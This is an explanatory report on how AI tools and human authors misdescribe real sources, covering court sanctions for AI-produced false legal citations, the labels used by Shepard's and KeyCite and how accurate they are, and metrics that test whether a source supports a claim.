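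The database also contains some ordinary mistakes. A researcher writing for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society downloaded 117 American cases involving lawyers and legal staff and had to remove three, two because they were actually about people representing themselves and one because it was a duplicate. Errors on that scale matter much less than the cases missing from the database.

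### Which rates can be compared

| Study | Rate | What counts as an error | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge | 25.4% | Any quotation error, major or minor | References in many studies, quotations in others |
| Baethge and Jergas | 16.9% (8.0% major) | The same | Quotations, partly estimated |
| Mogull | 14.5% | The same | Quotations, estimated |
| Magesh and colleagues | 17% to 33% | A false statement, or a true one with the wrong source | Questions, including those left unanswered |
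| Wu and colleagues | About 30% | A statement that no cited source supports | Statements by GPT-4o with web search |
| Jeong | 10.6% or 15.9% | A source that gives the claim no support | Citations that lead to a real source |
| Charlotin, January 2026 | 34% | A misrepresented source that a court noticed | Rulings that deal with AI errors |

The most comparable figures are the 8.0% of human quotations with major errors and Jeong's 10.6% or 15.9%. Both studies count individual citations of real biomedical sources and check for a serious lack of support. Taken at face value, the models misdescribed sources up to twice as often as human authors. But people judged the human citations, while language models judged Jeong's and flagged more of them than a human reader did in the spot check. The real difference could therefore be small or zero.

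The legal rates can't go into the same comparison, because they apply to whole answers. If each citation has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with *n* citations contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 8% and five citations, the result is 34%, so a tool exactly as careful as the average medical author could produce a rate like the one for AI-Assisted Research. In practice the result would probably be lower, since errors tend to cluster. In Wu and colleagues' test, 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and just under half of its answers contained at least one such statement. If those failures had been independent, the share would have been just over half for answers with only two statements, and higher for longer answers.

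Charlotin's 34% is close to both of these numbers by coincidence. His database includes only rulings where a court has already dealt with an AI error, so the percentage doesn't measure how often filings in general misdescribe a case.

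## Is misdescribing a real source worse than inventing one?

Someone who calls misdescription the worse error may mean that it is harder to detect, more common or more harmful, and each of these could be true without the others. The first claim is the clearest, because looking up a misdescribed source confirms that it exists. Misdescription also seems to be more common in systems that search for sources, such as the ones Jeong audited, though perhaps not in models that cite from memory. Neither point shows that misdescription does more harm.

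A simple formula keeps the three claims apart. For either kind of error:

total harm = *n* × [*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

Here *n* is the number of errors, *d* is the share caught, *c* is the cost of dealing with a caught error, and *L* is the damage from an uncaught one. In the hypothetical filings above, courts notice 60% of the 100 invented cases and 10% of the 300 misdescribed ones, so they miss 40 inventions and 270 misdescriptions. The missed misdescriptions do more damage overall unless each invention does nearly seven times as much as each misdescription. But courts have to deal with 60 inventions and only 30 misdescriptions, so most of the visible cost may well come from inventions.

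Verma argues that misdescription becomes more consequential as invented sources become easier to catch. This is true in aggregate, because catching more invented sources leaves misdescriptions with a larger share of the remaining damage, but it doesn't make any single misdescription worse.

### When nobody catches the error

If nobody checks the citation, a misdescribed source looks the same as an invented one. In either case, a judge who trusts a legal brief sees a statement of law followed by a plausible reference, and the damage depends mainly on whether the statement is true.

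Two examples come from briefs filed for Glenn Whiting, who had sued a Tennessee city over an incident at its fireworks show. Judge John K. Bush (2026) lists the briefs' errors in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, his opinion for the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee. One brief cited *United States v. Alvarez* for the rule that the First Amendment doesn't protect knowingly false statements of fact. The lead opinion in *Alvarez* rejects any such general rule, so a judge who relied on the brief would have got the law backwards. The same brief quoted *In re Continental Vending Machine Corp.* on why judges must step aside from cases in which they have been witnesses. The quoted words aren't in that decision, but the decision does support the point, so relying on the quotation wouldn't have misled a judge about the law.

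A misdescribed source can survive a quick check that would expose an invented one. A search for *Alvarez* leads to a real Supreme Court case, and a reader in a hurry may stop there. Court rulings can't tell us how often this happens, but they show that even opposing lawyers, who have every reason to read closely, can miss a lot.

In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), Sylvia Noland's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had relied on ChatGPT and other chatbots for a brief. Twenty-one of its 23 case quotations were false, though most of the cases were real. The opposing lawyers answered his arguments on their merits and apparently noticed nothing until the court demanded an explanation. In a dispute between IBSpot.com and Lifetime Well, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight citations that gave no support, came from the wrong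 jurisdiction or misquoted the source. The opposing lawyers had flagged one false quotation, but they may have seen others and decided not to spend space on them.

*Noland* also weakens the contrast between misdescribing a source and inventing one, because an invented case, though easy to detect, still gets through if nobody looks it up. At least one of the cases Mostafavi cited, *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, appears not to exist, and his opponents missed that too.

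In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the judges' first clue to the problems in a defense brief was its file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". Steven Howe, the court-appointed defense lawyer, had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, to write the first draft. When the judges went through the brief, they found three quotations they couldn't trace to any source and false accounts of two earlier rulings. They might have found these errors without the file name, but checking whether the cited authorities existed wouldn't have revealed them, because the authorities were real.

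A misdescription may also spread further than an invented citation. If a judge repeats one in an opinion, later lawyers can cite that opinion, and lower courts may have to follow it, without anyone checking the original case. With an invented case, the next person who tries to read it is more likely to notice the error. The citations of the Newcastle-Ottawa commentary are a likely medical example of this spread. Rulings like *Noland* and *Farris* aren't legal examples, because the judges caught those errors before relying on them.

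### The case against inventions

An invented case is stronger proof of neglect than a misdescribed one. A lawyer can misdescribe a real decision after misreading it, or after understanding it but stretching it to support an argument, but can't have read a decision that doesn't exist. The difference is smaller when the description is badly wrong. The judges in *Noland* concluded that Mostafavi hadn't read the real cases he cited either. He had quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on the purpose of a rule about summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), but *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment.

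Invented citations also waste time, since it is hard to be sure that something doesn't exist. One of the Whiting briefs cited "Berg v. Knox Cnty." for a rule about biased judges. The Sixth Circuit tried the database number, searched its own archive and found three lower-court decisions with a similar name, none of which discussed the subject. A real case at least gives the reader something to check. Bush could refute the claim about *Alvarez* with one sentence from the opinion, though somebody had to find it first.

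An invented case can even enter the legal record. When Castel ruled in *Mata*, he attached the fake "Varghese" opinion, watermarked with an instruction not to cite it. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both copied the opinion's full text into their databases, with links that led to other fake cases. Within a few days they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Both companies now put warnings on rulings that discuss such citations and try not to link the citations. By June 2026 only one other court had cited "Varghese", in an opinion about the danger of made-up cases.

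Publishers could contain the invented case "Varghese" because no lawyer needs to cite it, but they can't remove links to *Alvarez*, a real case that lawyers have good reasons to cite. Lexis plans to tell readers when a flagged citation attributes a fictional holding to a real case. These warnings help only if someone has spotted the problem.

Castel also worried about the reputations of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions, and Bush repeats the point. A false account of a real ruling can do similar harm. In *Vechtel v. Gershoni*, an Israeli case in Charlotin's database, the judge came across a supposed quotation from one of her own judgments. That judgment didn't contain the words or address the legal question at stake.

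### What courts have done

Courts have mostly treated the two errors as one breach of duty. The judges in *Noland* wrote that lawyers must read the authorities they cite and check that they "stand for the propositions for which they are cited". Mostafavi had argued that his legal points were sound despite the problems with his citations. The judges disagreed, and added that it was his job to find support for those points. They ordered him to pay the court $10,000, but awarded his opponents no legal fees, partly because they hadn't reported the false citations.

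The judges' vocabulary can hide how much of the problem is misdescription. In *Noland*, "fabricated legal authority" includes false quotations from real cases. Bush's reasoning in *Whiting* concentrates on "fake cases", but the 27 entries in his appendix are mostly about real ones:

| What the entry concerns | Entries |
|---|---|
| A real legal authority, misquoted or misdescribed | 17 |
| A case or section of a statute that the judges couldn't find | 2 |
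| A real case name with a reference that leads elsewhere | 1 |
| The trial record or the parties' briefs | 7 |

Six of the 17 involve the same false quotation from *Adcock-Ladd v. Secretary of the Treasury*, which the lawyers used in four briefs. Counting distinct errors would give a lower number, but real authorities would still far outnumber invented ones.

Bush ordered Whiting's lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to pay $15,000 each, plus the other side's legal fees and double its costs. Three weeks later, a different panel of the same court took Howe, whose authorities were all real, off his case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline, but didn't fine him. The difference may reflect the lawyers' conduct rather than leniency towards misdescription. Howe had admitted his errors and had no disciplinary record, while Irion and Egli had refused to answer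 the court's questions, accused it of harassment and been disciplined before for lack of candor. The *Farris* panel wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve him".

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) also applied one rule to both errors. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, it found that five lawyers had broken Rule 11(b), which covers what a signature certifies, by signing filings with "fabricated and misrepresented legal authority". It based the sanctions on each lawyer's role.

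Smaller cases don't suggest a fixed scale either. Among Charlotin's entries for May 2025, a lawyer in Ontario received a warning for one misrepresented case, and a lawyer in Hawaii paid $100 for one invented case. In *USA v. Burke*, a filing had 13 false quotations from cases and four misrepresented cases, but no invented cases. The court dismissed the motion and ordered a new version without the false citations.

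### A correction that kept the error

In January 2026, Richard Rollo, a Delaware lawyer, filed a brief in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. Five days later, the other side pointed out fictitious citations and false quotations in it, and Rollo filed a corrected brief the next day. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found in *Leiske v. Kidd* that he had removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but left the statements in.

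One of these cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for others, "almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". *Perconti* is about using a company's money for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

Removing the quotation marks turned a false quotation into a false paraphrase, which is harder to detect because readers can't check it by searching for the exact words. Rollo then insisted that his authorities "are real" and supported his arguments, and complained that the other lawyers should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer submits false citations. She also wrote that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to check citations to a paralegal, much less to an AI program.

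*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but did not penalize his firm. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and Rollo chaired its AI subcommittee. His clients had won the fee dispute in February, so the false citations had not caused them to lose.

### Arguable readings and false statements

A lawyer may argue for a debatable reading of a case, but the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which individual states adapt for their own codes of conduct, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court. It also requires them to correct any false statement of material law they have already made. The official comment on the rule adds that lawyers don't have to present the law disinterestedly.

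*United States v. Anthony*, one of the cases Howe misdescribed, illustrates the difference. The Sixth Circuit set aside a sentence increase for leading a criminal group, on a narrow question of how to count under the sentencing rules. A lawyer could cite *Anthony* to argue that judges should apply such increases cautiously. That argument may be weak, but a court can weigh it against the opinion. Howe's brief instead claimed that the Sixth Circuit had found no evidence that the defendant supervised anyone, when the defendant had conceded that he did.

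Bush made a similar distinction when he counted the errors in *Whiting*. He included only clear errors, left out typos and anything arguable, and noted that the total would otherwise have been far higher. Researchers who count mischaracterizations also have to decide which errors to include.

The word "knowingly" in Rule 3.3 seems to leave out lawyers who never opened the case and so didn't know they were misdescribing it. Other rules cover them. Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, and under Rule 11 a signature certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports the argument.

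Lawyers can't easily plead ignorance once someone has pointed out an error, so their response can matter more than the original mistake. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed false quotations and misstated holdings, then told the court he had filed a draft by accident, without mentioning that the errors came from an AI tool. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor by giving this explanation.

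### Florida's rule

Courts disagree about whether AI calls for new rules. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit said it had proposed such a rule and then dropped it. Many commenters had argued that existing rules already required lawyers to be accurate.

Florida changed its rules in May 2026, when its Supreme Court decided in *In re Amendments* (2026) that anyone who signs a court filing, lawyer or not, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Judges can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The rule took effect in June and replaced various local orders requiring people to disclose their use of AI.

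Under the older part of the rule, signers vouch for "good grounds" only to the best of their knowledge. The new clause has no such qualification, so a lawyer who honestly believed a chatbot's citation would apparently still be in breach if the case didn't exist.

It is less clear whether the clause covers misdescription. "Accurately cited" could mean only that the name, volume and page are right. On that narrow reading, a citation to *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a defamation rule it doesn't contain would pass. The phrase could also mean that the authority supports the claim, and the court's concern about content that "appears plausible but is in fact inaccurate" favors this broader reading. But neither the rule nor the official commentary defines the phrase. On the narrow reading, a judge considering a misdescribed case would have to rely instead on the requirement of good grounds, which excuses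 a signer who sincerely believed the description.

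## How do legal citators classify what one case does to another?

American lawyers have been labeling how courts treat each other's decisions for about two centuries, so anyone measuring misdescription might hope to reuse their labels. The labels appear in citators, which are indexes of the later cases that cite a decision. Citators describe how some of those cases treated the decision with a short phrase, such as "distinguished by" or "overruled by", and put a colored symbol beside the original case to warn of the most negative treatment. The two main American citators are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, which is part of Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Bloomberg Law has its own, BCite.

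*Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016), a study of how accurately citators apply their labels, traces the idea to the early nineteenth century. The jurist Joseph Story suggested marking the cases in a table with letters, such as D for doubted and O for overruled, and his friend Simon Greenleaf compiled a book of overruled cases. Lawyers still use citators mainly for Greenleaf's purpose, to avoid relying on a decision that a later court has rejected.

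### A case's own history and its treatment elsewhere

A citator records two kinds of events. Purdue Global's *Using KeyCite* explains that a case's subsequent history is what happened to it on appeal, while its treatment is what courts did with it in later cases. If the landlord in the invented case of *Harrow v. Pell* appeals and the state's supreme court reverses the decision, the reversal is history because it is part of the same lawsuit. If a different tenant sues a different landlord and the judge refuses to apply *Harrow* because the lease had unusual terms, the refusal is treatment.

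A reversal cancels the judgment, so Harrow's landlord would no longer owe damages. When a court overrules a case in a later lawsuit, the old judgment normally stands, but lawyers can no longer rely on the rule behind it.

LexisNexis' *Shepard's Editorial Phrases* includes the label "affirmed on other grounds by", which means that the higher court upheld the result but disagreed with the reasoning. If the supreme court had affirmed *Harrow* on other grounds, a lawyer who wrote only that it had "affirmed *Harrow*" would be right about who won but could badly mislead a judge about the rule.

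### What the labels in Shepard's mean

LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal Indicators and Analysis Phrases* defines the most common labels for how one case treats another. The table lists them from most damaging to most favorable.

| Symbol | Label | What the later court did |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Overruled by | Expressly overruled or disapproved all or part of the case |
| Red | Abrogated by | Overruled or departed from the case in effect, without saying so |
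| Orange box with a Q | Questioned by | Questioned whether the case is still valid because of something that has happened since, such as an overruling or a new statute |
| Yellow triangle | Limited | Restated the rule more narrowly |
| Yellow triangle | Criticized by | Disagreed with the reasoning or result, perhaps without the power to change the case's authority |
| Yellow triangle | Distinguished by | Found that the facts differed or that the law applied differently |
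| Blue circle with an A | Explained by | Interpreted or clarified the case in a significant way |
| Green diamond | Followed by | Relied on the case as controlling or persuasive authority |

The LexisNexis guide mentions "limited" as an example of yellow treatment but doesn't define it. The wording in the table follows how the political scientists Spriggs and Hansford describe limiting a precedent in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent* (2002).

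The colors give an official order of severity, but the order of the three yellow labels is less certain. Spriggs and Hansford report that the Shepard's manual describes "distinguished" as the weakest form of negative treatment. Other companies group the labels differently. The citator in vLex's *Cert*, for example, puts "criticize" in its orange group, alongside "disagree" and "decline to follow".

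Shepard's labels a case "questioned" only when a later event casts doubt on it, and the judge who mentions that event may have no opinion about the original reasoning. A judge who simply thinks the reasoning was bad has "criticized" the case. "Questioned" is easy to misread because, in ordinary English, a judge who questions a decision thinks it may be wrong.

LexisNexis also has separate labels for opinions that damage a case and opinions that only report that an earlier decision damaged it. For example, "Abrogated by" is red, while "Abrogated as stated in" is orange. A single abrogation can therefore put both a red and an orange entry in the same list.

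Most citations get no treatment label. Spriggs and Hansford explain that a Shepard's editor will record a treatment only if the later opinion contains specific language about the earlier case. For example, the editor can record that the Supreme Court followed a precedent if the Court writes that the precedent "required" its conclusion, but not if the Court merely cites it in a list.

Requiring express language makes the labels easier to check, but it misses courts that ignore a precedent or contradict it without saying so. "Abrogated by" is an exception that covers some of these silent departures, but an editor who uses it has to interpret what the court did.

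Few citations pass this test in Spriggs and Hansford's data. They took 182 Supreme Court cases from two terms in the 1990s and listed all 10,842 Supreme Court precedents since 1946 that the parties and their supporters had cited in their briefs. According to Shepard's, the Court's majority opinions followed 145 of these and treated 105 negatively. Only 14 of the 105 negative treatments were stronger than distinguishing. The other 97.7% of the precedents had no label, or at most "explained".

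### KeyCite's flags and phrases

KeyCite has fewer symbols. According to Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite on Westlaw*, a red flag means that a document is no longer good law for at least one point it contains, and a yellow flag means that it has some negative treatment. Neither flag shows whether the problem affects the point a lawyer is citing the document for. A brief may cite a red-flagged case for a rule that no court has doubted.

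A phrase beside the flag gives more detail, but when Kirschenfeld studied KeyCite, Thomson Reuters didn't define these phrases. Kirschenfeld had to write definitions, with the help of two dictionaries, to judge KeyCite's accuracy. Across 116 cases with yellow flags, Kirschenfeld counted 18 phrases, including "declined to extend by", "rejected by" and "not followed as dicta". Shepard's used only five phrases for the 57 of those cases that it marked with a yellow or orange symbol.

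This has changed, at least in Canada, where Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite treatment definitions for cases* defines each label. It is unclear whether American subscribers now have an equivalent. The Canadian list is less precise than Shepard's, since "not followed" covers both cases that a later court expressly overruled and cases that it just didn't apply.

Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Tip of the Week* describes an "Overruling Risk" icon, which warns that a case may be unsound because it relies on an overruled case. The icon can appear even if no later court has mentioned the case at risk. Thomson Reuters' *What is a citator?* describes a newer feature that summarizes up to 20 documents that treat a case negatively.

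### *Brandenburger v. Thompson*

In one of Kirschenfeld's examples, Shepard's and KeyCite labeled the same treatment differently. *Brandenburger v. Thompson* is a 1974 decision of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Both citators listed *Clemons v. Runck* (1975) as the later case most damaging to it, but Shepard's labeled *Brandenburger* "questioned by" *Clemons*, while KeyCite labeled it "disagreed with by" *Clemons*.

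*Clemons* came from a federal trial court in Ohio, and the passage concerns who pays for a lawsuit. Each side in an American case normally pays its own lawyers, but several courts had made an exception, known as the private attorney general theory, for people whose lawsuits enforced important public policies. The Ohio court listed five decisions that had recognized this exception, including *Brandenburger*. It then noted that the Supreme Court had "expressly disapproved" the exception for federal courts in *Alyeska Pipeline*.

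"Questioned by" fits this passage because the Ohio court reported a development since 1974 that undermined *Brandenburger*. "Disagreed with by" doesn't fit, because the disagreement was the Supreme Court's, and the Ohio court gave no opinion of its own about whether *Brandenburger* was right. A lawyer who trusted KeyCite's phrase might misdescribe *Clemons* by writing that an Ohio court had rejected the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

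Shepard's other labels show how fine these distinctions are. The Ohio court couldn't have overruled *Brandenburger*, because a trial court can't overrule an appeals court, let alone one in another part of the country. It didn't distinguish the case either, because it never compared the facts. But "abrogated as stated in", which is on LexisNexis' current list, would fit at least as well as "questioned by". So although only one of the two labels Kirschenfeld compared is accurate, Shepard's has at least one other accurate label.

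### How reliable are the labels?

Researchers have reached very different conclusions about whether lawyers can trust these labels. The most favorable came from Spriggs and Hansford (2000), in *Measuring Legal Change*, who wanted to know whether political scientists could use Shepard's as data. They ran three checks:

| Question | What they examined |
|---|---|
| Does Shepard's list every case that an opinion cites? | 300 cited cases in 25 Supreme Court opinions |
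| Do its editors consistently separate treatment from mere citation? | 252 cases that cite 25 Supreme Court decisions |
| Do they choose the right kind of treatment? | 602 treatments, which the researchers labeled again using the Shepard's training manual |

Shepard's hadn't missed any of the 300 citations. For the second check, the researchers used kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

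κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two coders agree on 90% of items and would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Spriggs and Hansford concluded that the labels were "quite reliable", though some categories were noticeably more reliable than others. Their 2002 summary of the three checks repeats this conclusion but omits the kappa values.

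Kirschenfeld's less favorable study began with 3,800 cases that Bad Law Bot, an automated citator from the research company Fastcase, had identified as damaged. The program searched opinions for standard phrases that courts use to report what has happened to a case. KeyCite had red flags on 91% of the 3,800 cases, yellow flags on 227 and no flag on 108. For the 116 yellow-flag cases whose negative entries in KeyCite all came from unrelated lawsuits, Kirschenfeld looked up which later case each citator ranked as the most negative.

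Shepard's and KeyCite picked the same later case for only 31 of the 116. Both used "distinguished by" for 12 of the 31, and their phrases were nearly identical for two more. Kirschenfeld read the opinions for the remaining 17 and found that Shepard's label was accurate in 11 and KeyCite's in nine, including five where both were accurate. Neither label was accurate in two. In a separate sample of 19 cases, 14 of the labels in Shepard's were accurate by LexisNexis' own definitions.

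The 17 cases are a harsh test because the citators disagreed on all of them. Kirschenfeld didn't check the 14 matching labels, but if all were right, Shepard's would have been accurate in 25 of 31 cases (81%) and KeyCite in 23 (74%). The sample is also small, and one person made all the judgments. Kirschenfeld accepts that the results can't show which citator is better.

An accurate label can also leave out something important. Shepard's labeled *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, one of the 17, "criticized by", and KeyCite labeled it "declined to follow by". Kirschenfeld accepted both labels. But Bad Law Bot had found a different opinion reporting that another court had overruled *Mulhall* "on other grounds", meaning on a different point from the one under discussion. Whether that matters depends on which part of *Mulhall* a lawyer wants to cite.

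In 2018, Paul Hellyer published the largest of these comparisons of citators. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* reviews the results. Hellyer collected 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite had labeled the later case's treatment of the earlier one negative. All three labeled the treatment negative in only 53 pairs, or 15%. Hellyer also read the opinions and found that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds.

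Some of the errors were serious. The sample included four cases that the Supreme Court later overruled. Each citator mislabeled at least one of them, and one citator mislabeled three. These mistakes also led the citators to mislabel other cases.

### Why the studies disagree

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Spriggs and Hansford tested whether someone else using the same manual would choose the same label. Kirschenfeld tested whether the label described the later opinion well, and Hellyer compared three companies, each with its own vocabulary. Editors can apply a definition consistently even if it misleads many readers.

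Spriggs and Hansford ran into this problem when they used Shepard's to study how the Supreme Court treats its own precedents. They read every case labeled "questioned" and removed nine in which the Court had only noted that Congress or an earlier opinion had already overturned the precedent. Those labels may have been correct under the manual, as "questioned by" was for *Brandenburger*, but they were wrong for a study of what the Court itself had done.

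The measured agreement depends on which citations are counted, too. Suppose two citators each cover the same 10,000 citations and label 200 of them as negative, but agree on only 100 of those. Hellyer's method counts only the 300 citations that at least one citator labeled as negative, so the agreement is a third. Counting all 10,000 raises it to 98%, because both citators treat 9,700 citations as not negative. Kappa is about 0.49 because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when citators label so few citations as negative.

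Kappa allows for much of this effect, so the choice of cases can't be the whole explanation. The studies also covered different kinds of opinions. Spriggs and Hansford studied Supreme Court opinions, which editors presumably read with special care. Hellyer's sample was broader, and the treatments that the citators missed completely were in unpublished opinions, which courts don't select for the official reports.

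Hellyer's result is probably more useful to lawyers, who need to know whether a citator will show that later decisions have damaged a case. Someone studying thousands of Supreme Court decisions at once can tolerate some wrong labels if the editors applied them consistently, so Spriggs and Hansford's result is more useful for that work.

### Can language models read treatment?

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models make mistakes about American case law. One task asked models whether two cases agreed or disagreed, and most did little better than guessing. The models had to answer from memory, so the task tested what they knew about the cases, not whether they could read an opinion and recognize how it treats an earlier case. The models tested are also several generations out of date.

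Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, gave models the text of opinions. They started with Hellyer's collection, which was better than raw citator data because Hellyer had corrected the labels. If a third of the labels in an answer key are wrong, a model that reads every opinion correctly will be marked wrong about a third of the time. Demir and Canbaz left out the pairs that Hellyer considered ambiguous and those whose later opinion they couldn't get from a free database, which left 239 pairs.

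Four models from 2025 then labeled how each later case had treated the earlier one. One version of the test offered five broad groups, such as "invalidated" and "limited or distinguished". The other offered more than a dozen specific labels like those in Shepard's. For 46 of the pairs, more than one specific label counted as correct.

| Test | Best model | Score | Score for always giving the most common answer |
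|---|---|---|---|
| Broad groups | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1% | About 65% |
| Specific labels | GPT-5-mini | 67.7% | About 55% |

"Limited or distinguished" was a correct answer for 156 of the 239 pairs, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65%. The best model scored 14 points higher. The weakest, Qwen3, scored 69% with a plain prompt and 53% after the researchers added three worked examples.

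The models did worse on the rarer labels that matter most to a lawyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9 of the 30 pairs in the "invalidated" group, which covers cases that a court had overruled, reversed, or reported as overruled. GPT-5-mini recognized only 2 of the 6 outright overrulings and none of the 9 treatments labeled "questioned". These samples are small, and newer and larger models would probably do better.

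Some of the errors are debatable. In *In re Hatfield*, a bankruptcy court complained that the rule from *In re Matthews* led to "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to follow it. The answer key labels this "not followed", which belongs to the "limited or distinguished" group. A model answered "criticized or questioned" and was marked wrong, although the court had plainly both criticized the rule and declined to follow it.

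It is also unclear how hard the reading task was. Demir and Canbaz write in their methods section that the models saw only the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case, but in their limitations section they write that the models saw the full opinion. If the models saw only those paragraphs, the task was easier, because they did not have to find the relevant passage themselves.

### A small test with related cases

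Verma tested whether models notice when a brief or opinion cites the wrong one of two related cases. The test starts with a paragraph that correctly cites a case, A, whose opinion distinguishes or criticizes another case, B. Verma replaced the citation to A with a citation to B and asked models whether the new citation supported the paragraph. B tends to look plausible because it deals with a similar legal question, but the paragraph was describing A.

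In discussing the study's limitations, Verma suggests that such errors may be even harder to catch than wrong page numbers. The results in the appendix point the other way:

| Error | Share that the 14 model configurations caught |
|---|---|
| Replaced with a case that A distinguishes | 71% to 100% |
| Replaced with a case that A criticizes | 68% to 95% |
| Wrong page, in court opinions | 37% to 61% |
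| Wrong page, in briefs | 52% to 83% |

Every model caught a larger share of both kinds of replacement than of the wrong pages in court opinions. The comparison with wrong pages in briefs is closer, and five of the fourteen models did worse on criticized cases than on those pages. Still, these figures give no sign that related cases are harder to catch in general. That makes sense, because B is a different case with its own text, while a wrong page comes from the right opinion and often discusses the same dispute.

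Verma also collected valid citations to cases involved in the same kinds of relationship and, more worryingly, some models rejected many of them. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 74% of the valid citations in the "distinguished" set, compared with 35% of valid citations to court opinions in the main experiment. But Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged none, so not all models have this problem. Each set had at most 37 citations, and the smallest had 17, so one answer there changes the rate by about six percentage points.

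Neither result shows whether models can identify how one case treats another. Verma asked them only whether B supported the paragraph, not what A had done to B. A model could pass by noticing that B was about something slightly different, without realizing that A had criticized B.

### Good law and accurate descriptions

A citator label describes the relationship between two court opinions, not what a brief or a chatbot has claimed about either of them. Even if every later court had followed *Blackwell v. Eskin*, the lawyer in Pennsylvania would still have been wrong to cite it for a defamation rule it doesn't contain. Conversely, the Ohio court correctly described *Brandenburger* as a case that had recognized the exception for legal fees, even though the exception no longer existed in federal courts.

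Checking a citator therefore doesn't replace reading the case. If a chatbot's answer cites a decision with a green diamond, the user learns that some other court has relied on that decision, but not for what point. KeyCite can narrow this down a little by showing which of a case's headnotes (short summaries of its points of law) a later opinion discusses. The user still has to compare the chatbot's claim with the headnote, and would do better to compare it with the cited opinion itself.

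Citators are more directly useful when the claim being checked is about how one case treated another. If a brief says the Supreme Court overruled a case, and Shepard's shows only that the Court distinguished it, the brief may well be wrong. The same labels could help researchers decide how serious such an error is. But Hellyer's four overruled cases are a reason for caution, because a checker who trusted the wrong citator would have accused an accurate lawyer of misdescribing the law.

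A citator can fail to record a misdescription that a judge has noticed, as one of Demir and Canbaz's examples shows. A benefits claimant had read *Kail v. Heckler*, a Ninth Circuit decision, too broadly, and the court corrected the mistake. The correct label is neutral, because the court narrowed the claimant's argument and left *Kail* as it was. A model instead labeled this as limiting *Kail*. At least one commercial citator had apparently also marked it as negative, since every neutral pair in Hellyer's collection began as a citator's error. Even with the correct label, someone searching a citator for misdescribed cases would see only another neutral citation.

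## How do entailment-based metrics decide whether a source supports a claim?

Researchers have built metrics that automatically compare a claim with the text of its source, which citators don't do. In most of these metrics, a program splits an answer into statements, usually sentences, and pairs each one with the passage it cites. A model then decides whether the passage entails the statement, and the program averages the verdicts.

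The model may be a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is fairly small and trained only to classify whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Or it may be an LLM judge, a general-purpose large language model instructed to decide whether a source supports a claim. Jeong used LLM judges for the biomedical citations.

### The "according to" test

Most of these metrics are based on a standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement *s* meets the standard for a passage *P* if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

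One of their examples is the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released. The passage gives his date of birth, February 25, 1943, and the month of the release, November 1968. It doesn't mention his age, but a reader can work it out, so the statement is attributable.

Nobody can judge whether a source supports "He was 25 years old" from that sentence alone, because it doesn't identify the person or the time. If the sentence comes from a conversation, annotators first have to use the earlier turns to work out what it means.

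The test doesn't check whether the source is right. If a passage gave the wrong release date, a statement repeating that date would still be attributable to it. This suits the study of mischaracterization, because a lawyer who accurately reports a badly reasoned opinion hasn't misdescribed it.

The words "ordinary listener" and "chosen level of confidence" leave room for careful annotators to disagree. In another example, a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the theatrical versions.

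### Citation recall and citation precision

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) replaced the human listener with an NLI model called TRUE. In their benchmark, ALCE, a system receives a question and a collection of 100-word passages, then writes an answer with up to three citations per sentence. Below, φ(*P*, *s*) is 1 if TRUE classifies *P* as entailing *s*, and 0 otherwise.

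Citation recall is the average score across sentences. A sentence *s* scores 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(all its cited passages joined together, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise. This differs from the recall of an error checker.

Citation precision is an average over citations. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't "irrelevant". A citation *c* is irrelevant if both of these are true:

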